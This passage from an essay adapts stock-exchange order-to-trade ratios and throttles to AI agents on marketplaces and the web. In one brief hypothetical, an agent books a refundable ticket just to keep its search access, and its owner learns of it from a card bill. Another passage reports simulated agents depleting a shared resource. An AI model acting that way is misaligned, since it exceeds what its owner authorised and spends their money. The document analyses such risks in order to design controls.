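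*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, sorts agent systems by who governs them. One organization may run all the agents, several may share an agreed set of rules, or the agents may meet on the open internet with no common authority. For systems with shared rules, the report suggests controls including quotas, prices, compulsory delays before a transaction takes effect, and circuit breakers. On the open internet, each organization can at least put hard limits on how fast its own agents act and how often they use their tools. Reid and colleagues liken these limits to circuit breakers in financial markets and acknowledge that choosing the thresholds is "non-trivial". The range of caps at European exchanges, from 50 to 5,000,000, suggests that choosing them is difficult there too.

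*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes that websites slow agents down instead of blocking them, with limits that depend on what an agent declares it is doing and whether it has logged in. It leaves the numbers to each site, as EU law leaves the maximum order-to-trade ratio to each trading venue. *Beyond the Sum* (2025) treats ordinary rate limits as a barrier to agents doing business, citing payment services that accept about 100 requests a minute. A single agent would rarely make that many payments, but a company running thousands of agents through one account might.

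*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the exchange rules on AI. It simulates a small exchange and tries several controls on scripted traders and on two of Anthropic's Claude models, including an order-to-trade ratio inspired by RTS 9. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates a market where customers' agents deal with businesses' agents, and measures how much the market's users gain. Researchers could use it to run the same market with and without a quota.

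### Three agents and one formula

For an agent, the equivalent of the RTS 9 formula would be:

action-to-outcome ratio = (number of actions / number of outcomes) − 1

Suppose an online marketplace lets agents ask sellers for prices. An action is a price request, and an outcome is a request that ends in a purchase. A shopper's agent asks for 300 prices and buys two laptops, so its ratio is 300/2 − 1 = 149. A spammer sends 15,000 requests and makes 150 purchases of $1 each to lower its ratio. A fraudulent agent uses stolen card details to buy 40 items, and every attempt succeeds.

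| Agent | Requests | Purchases | Ratio | With a limit of 100 | With a limit of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopper | 300 | 2 | 149 | Stopped | Allowed |
| Spammer without padding | 15,000 | 0 | None | Stopped | Stopped |
| Spammer with padding | 15,000 | 150 | 99 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Fraudster | 40 | 40 | 0 | Allowed | Allowed |

(The spammer without padding has no ratio, so the table treats it as ESMA treats a member with no trades.)

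A limit of 100 stops the innocent shopper but lets through both the padded spammer and the fraudster. A limit of 200 lets through all three. The padding costs the spammer $150, or nothing if it can return the goods for a refund. The quota does stop an agent that sends thousands of requests and buys nothing, which would include a careless spammer or a program stuck in a loop. This is useful, since much of the traffic that disappeared in Milan may have come from badly written programs.

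The marketplace could add a second ratio by value, as RTS 9 adds one by volume. If the shopper asks only about $500 laptops, its ratio by value is also 149. If the spammer asks about the same laptops but buys $1 items, its ratio by value is almost 50,000, so a limit of 200 would separate the two. But a spammer who only wants to burden the sellers could ask about $1 items instead, which would bring its ratio by value back to 99.

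The fraudster's case resembles Knight Capital's on a smaller scale, and a cap on the order-to-trade ratio won't catch it, but a spending cap might. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) reports a simulation of 400 trading agents in which two controls removed the crashes the agents had caused. Those controls were hard limits that the AI model couldn't override and a fast way to interrupt trading without waiting for the model. The paper recommends fixed loss limits for each security, sector and day. Reid and colleagues suggest human approval above a set value and a cooling-off period before a purchase becomes final, which would also give a cardholder time to object.

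### What counts as an action

RTS 9 gives different messages different weights, and quotas on AI agents need such weights more than limits on traders do. Reading a web page makes almost no work for the site's owner, a fare search makes an airline calculate prices, and a proposed code change can take someone an afternoon to review. A sensible quota would weight each action by the work it makes for whoever receives it.

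Trading venues that take orders over the internet already have to decide how to count bundled orders. Kraken, a cryptocurrency exchange, lets derivatives customers use 500 points every ten seconds, and counts a batch as nine points plus one for each order in it. Ten orders in one batch use 19 points, while ten batches of one would use 100. OCX, a small venue, counts 20 quotes sent together as a single request under its *Rate limits*. Customers there will bundle whatever they can, so the count will be a poor measure of the work involved. Hyperliquid counts a batch once against the limit on a network address but counts every request in it against the customer's own limit. This seems the best of the three, because the first limit protects the connection and the second reflects the work the exchange has to do.

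An agent should also be able to undo actions after it has used up its quota, just as CME lets firms cancel orders when they can't send new ones. Otherwise an agent that booked the wrong hotel might have to wait until the next day to cancel. But if withdrawals are unlimited and don't count against the quota, agents have an incentive to submit and withdraw requests repeatedly, as can happen under GitHub's cap on open pull requests.

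Nandi and colleagues tested a compromise, a throttle that always lets cancellations through but blocks new orders from a trader who has submitted at least 20 in the past half hour and cancelled more than 90% of them. It restricted one legitimate trader heavily, a scripted market maker that quotes in large sizes and replaces its quotes often. With the throttle and the other controls on, the market maker traded 14% less in 12-minute sessions, mostly because of the throttle, and 75% less in one-hour sessions. The throttle let it resume each time, but it soon exceeded the limit again.

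### What counts as an outcome

A marketplace that handles payment can count purchases as reliably as an exchange counts trades. A count that depends on someone else's software is less reliable, as the jump in OpenAI's crawl-to-refer ratio showed.

A minimum size makes it more expensive to pad a transaction count, as in Oslo. Counting the money traded instead of the number of transactions deters padding more. Under Hyperliquid's rule, 150 trades of $1 would earn no more requests than one trade of $150, and the exchange rejects orders below $10 anyway. If buyers can return goods, a marketplace would have to wait until the refund period ends before counting the sale.

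A quota that rises with completed deals would also have to exclude deals between agents with the same owner, which can happen without any intent to cheat. When Nandi and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to make a market with no controls in place, it traded with itself in 10 of 30 sessions because its new orders matched offers it had already posted. Counting those trades would have increased the model's quota because of its mistakes.

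A quota based on outcomes can also push agents into unwanted deals, as Farmer and Skouras feared would happen with trading firms. A person told to buy something or lose access can decide that the access isn't worth it. An agent told to find the cheapest flight might book a refundable ticket just to keep searching, and its owner might learn of the purchase from a credit card bill. Reid and colleagues describe this as a gap between what an agent's owner specified and how the agent interprets it while running.

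### Agents with no outcomes

Many useful agents never complete a transaction. One might watch fares for someone who decides not to travel, or check whether shops are still selling a recalled toy. ESMA's rule for members with no trades would be too strict for these agents, and Xetra's floor of one trade would help them only a little. A large fixed allowance like Eurex's would help more.

Hyperliquid's solution might suit agents better than traders. An account that has used up its allowance can still send one request every ten seconds, or 8,640 a day. A market maker can't work at that speed. An agent that checks 300 prices every morning would hardly be affected, while one copying a catalog of a million products would need almost four months.

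Moltbook shows how much a tight limit on new agents, which have no track record, can reduce their activity. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) describes Moltbook as a Reddit-style social network for AI agents, which opened on January 27, 2026. From February 8, Moltbook limited each agent to 3 posts, 20 comments and one new community in its first 24 hours. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that agents' average number of first-day actions fell by 88%, from 32.9 to 4.0.

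The new average is far below the 24 actions that the rule allows, which suggests that a few agents had been doing most of the posting. For example, if 97 of every 100 newcomers took three actions each and the other three took 1,000 each, the average would be 32.9, and capping those three at 24 would lower it to 3.6. But Moltbook was less than two weeks old and growing fast, and there was no comparison group, so part of the fall may come from a change in who was joining.

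### How long to count for

Someone planning a holiday may have an agent search for three weeks and buy once. That agent would breach a daily ratio on 20 of the 21 days, so a month is a more natural period, and Duffel uses it for fare searches. But a monthly ratio is far too slow to catch an agent in a loop, which could send a month's worth of requests in a morning. Exchanges combine a per-second throttle with a fee or ratio over a longer period, and there's no obvious reason to treat agents differently.

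A message throttle will do little to limit an AI model's own decisions, which can be slow. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* found that one trading system took more than four minutes per decision, which works out to fewer than 360 a day. Heavy traffic comes from ordinary programs that an agent writes or runs, and from many agents working at once.

Whatever period a quota covers, agents need to know where they stand, as firms do at Eurex and didn't in Canada. OCX goes further than Eurex's half-hourly reports by including in each rejection the number of milliseconds to wait before trying again, which a program can follow automatically.

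### Agents that serve other people

Nandi and colleagues took a ratio from RTS 9 that divides new orders plus cancellations by trades. They set the threshold to flag at most 5% of the legitimate sessions they used for calibration. In new legitimate sessions, it flagged 23 of 500, or 4.6%. Of those 23, 22 came from the large market maker's 100 sessions and one came from the other four traders' 400. A designer who looked only at the average would think the limit was working and miss that it flagged more than a fifth of the market maker's sessions.

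Even agents built on the same model can need different quotas if their roles differ. In one experiment in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), sellers sent about three times as many orders as buyers, although the two sides initiated about the same number of trades. The sellers held out for profit and lowered their prices in small steps. An order cap that suited the buyers would have stopped the sellers partway through bargaining or pushed them to make bigger concessions, so it would probably have moved money from one side to the other.

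Exchanges give market makers higher limits, typically ten times higher at Xetra and OCX. The equivalent of market makers among AI agents would be comparison services, or sellers' agents that answer thousands of buyers. Eurex ties its higher allowance to how well a firm quotes, so the firm must continue to quote well to keep it. It's harder to write such a duty for a comparison service, but a marketplace could at least check how many real customers see the service's results.

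A tier based on declared intent, as in *Towards an Agent-First Web*, is weaker because operators can declare any purpose for free. They would presumably declare whichever one came with the highest limit, much as traders in India moved their orders into the price band that didn't count toward the order-to-trade ratio. The same proposal also lets an agent that logs in use its owner's subscription, which is a stronger basis for a limit because someone has paid for it.

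### A charge or a hard stop

*Internal APIs Are All You Need* (2026) proposes a marketplace where agents look up how to use websites without a browser. Each query would cost $0.001 to $0.005, whether or not the agent went on to install anything. At those rates, the shopper's 300 requests would cost between 30 cents and $1.50, and the spammer's 15,000 between $15 and $75. The shopper fares much better under this fee than under a ratio limit of 100. Extra purchases don't reduce the bill, so padding is pointless. Whether the fee stops the spammer depends on what the spam is worth. The fee also requires an account to bill.

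A hard stop works better against sudden overload, as on exchanges, but it can take effect at a bad moment. It could cut off an agent that has booked a flight but not a hotel. Agents therefore need a small reserve allowance to finish or undo what they have started.

Agents that share an allowance can also use it up at each other's expense. Reid and colleagues give the example of a team of agents that draws on one daily pool of credits. Each agent uses as many credits as help its own task, so the pool runs out early and all of them stall, including the ones that used little. Trading programs that share a session at CME can block each other in the same way.

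### One person, 88 agents

Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents in early 2026. The security firm Wiz found about 17,000 people behind them, an average of 88 agents each, Fortune (2026) reported. With a limit of 24 actions per new agent, someone who registered 88 agents in one day could still take 2,112 actions.

A pure ratio does not have this weakness, because splitting the Milan firm in two would not have reduced its total excess. The weakness comes from the free allowance, which lets honest newcomers in but also gives more free requests to anyone who creates another identity. Under Hyperliquid's *Rate limits and user limits*, sub-accounts count as separate users, so ten of them start with 100,000 free requests instead of 10,000. By contrast, OCX adds up each user's activity across all of that user's credentials, and China's financial futures exchange combines accounts under common control.

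Message throttles and order-to-trade caps both depend on knowing who the user is. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), which proposes rules for knowledge bases that agents maintain, notes that someone can create thousands of agent identities at almost no cost. Limits on each identity then achieve little, so it recommends limiting how fast people can create identities and charging operators to register them. A $1 charge for an identity with 24 free actions works out to about four cents an action. Tomašev and colleagues would go further by tying each agent, including agents that other agents create, to the verified legal identity of its owner.

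A quota per operator is hard to set when the operator is a company whose assistant has a million users. One allowance for the whole company would be far too small, and a million separate ones are reasonable only if the users are real. Counting by the person an agent represents seems fairer. Pooling customers under one quota could also let a spammer hide among a large operator's ordinary customers, much as a fast trader in Milan could have used its broker's other clients to lower its ratio.

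### Where the precedent holds

Exchanges could enforce their limits because they admit their own members, receive messages in a standard format, have one obvious outcome to count (a trade) and control all access to trading. A marketplace that requires registration and handles payment has nearly all of these advantages. It can log each request and purchase, and it can suspend an operator that breaks the rules. Airline booking systems already write search allowances into their contracts.

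Membership matters less than you might expect, since Hyperliquid makes every user pay trading costs to earn more requests. Moltbook also controlled access to its platform, so its first-day rule could take effect immediately. But nobody can say what counts as a successful comment, so a platform like Moltbook can use caps and throttles, though it would struggle to define an equivalent of the order-to-trade ratio.

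There is a good argument that marketplaces should impose limits rather than rely on operators to restrain themselves, since an operator that holds its agents back would lose out to those that don't. Reid and colleagues cite simulations in which AI agents sharing a renewable resource, such as a fishery, used it up quickly in most rounds, although a sustainable strategy was available.

The exchange record is still a warning to marketplaces. In Milan, a charge that probably affected seven firms reduced the volume on offer to all traders, including on rival venues. Judged only by the order-to-trade ratio, the charge would have looked like a success. Marketplaces should therefore also track how quickly buyers get answers, how many sellers respond and what prices people pay. They have the advantage of being able to run proper tests. For example, an operator could give a random half of its new agents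 a higher limit and compare the results.

A quota on each agent also can't prevent trouble caused by many agents acting alike. In one of Reid and colleagues' examples, a small price cut by one energy seller leads a large share of customers' agents to switch to it at once. The seller then raises its price, and the agents all move to another seller. Each agent may have sent one request and made one purchase, for a ratio of zero. Pauses and compulsory delays address this problem, as trading halts do on exchanges.

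### The open web

Most agent traffic goes to websites that have no members and can't reliably tell who is visiting. An agent blocked under one identity can return under another, or pose as an ordinary browser, as Cloudflare accused Perplexity's crawler of doing.

When an AI agent spreads its requests across many shops, no single shop can calculate its overall ratio of requests to purchases, even if the agent is honest. Suppose a shopping agent sends three requests to each of 100 separate online shops and buys from two of them. Its ratio is 149 (300 requests divided by two purchases, minus one), but the other 98 shops each see only three requests and no purchase. European exchanges also see only their own part of a trader's activity, but there are few enough of them for one regulator to cover them all, as Canada's regulator did in its market.

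Message throttles carry over to AI agents better than order-to-trade ratio caps, because a website can limit each connection's requests per minute without knowing what the requests led to. Throttles do little against an operator that uses thousands of connections, but they stop a single faulty program.

Someone could in principle add up the shopper's requests across all 100 shops. Reid and colleagues describe how organizations that share rules could combine their logs, using a common identity system and signed records. The open web has no body that could require shops to take part. Such a body would hold a list of everything people's agents had looked at, and limiting price requests is a weak reason to create one.
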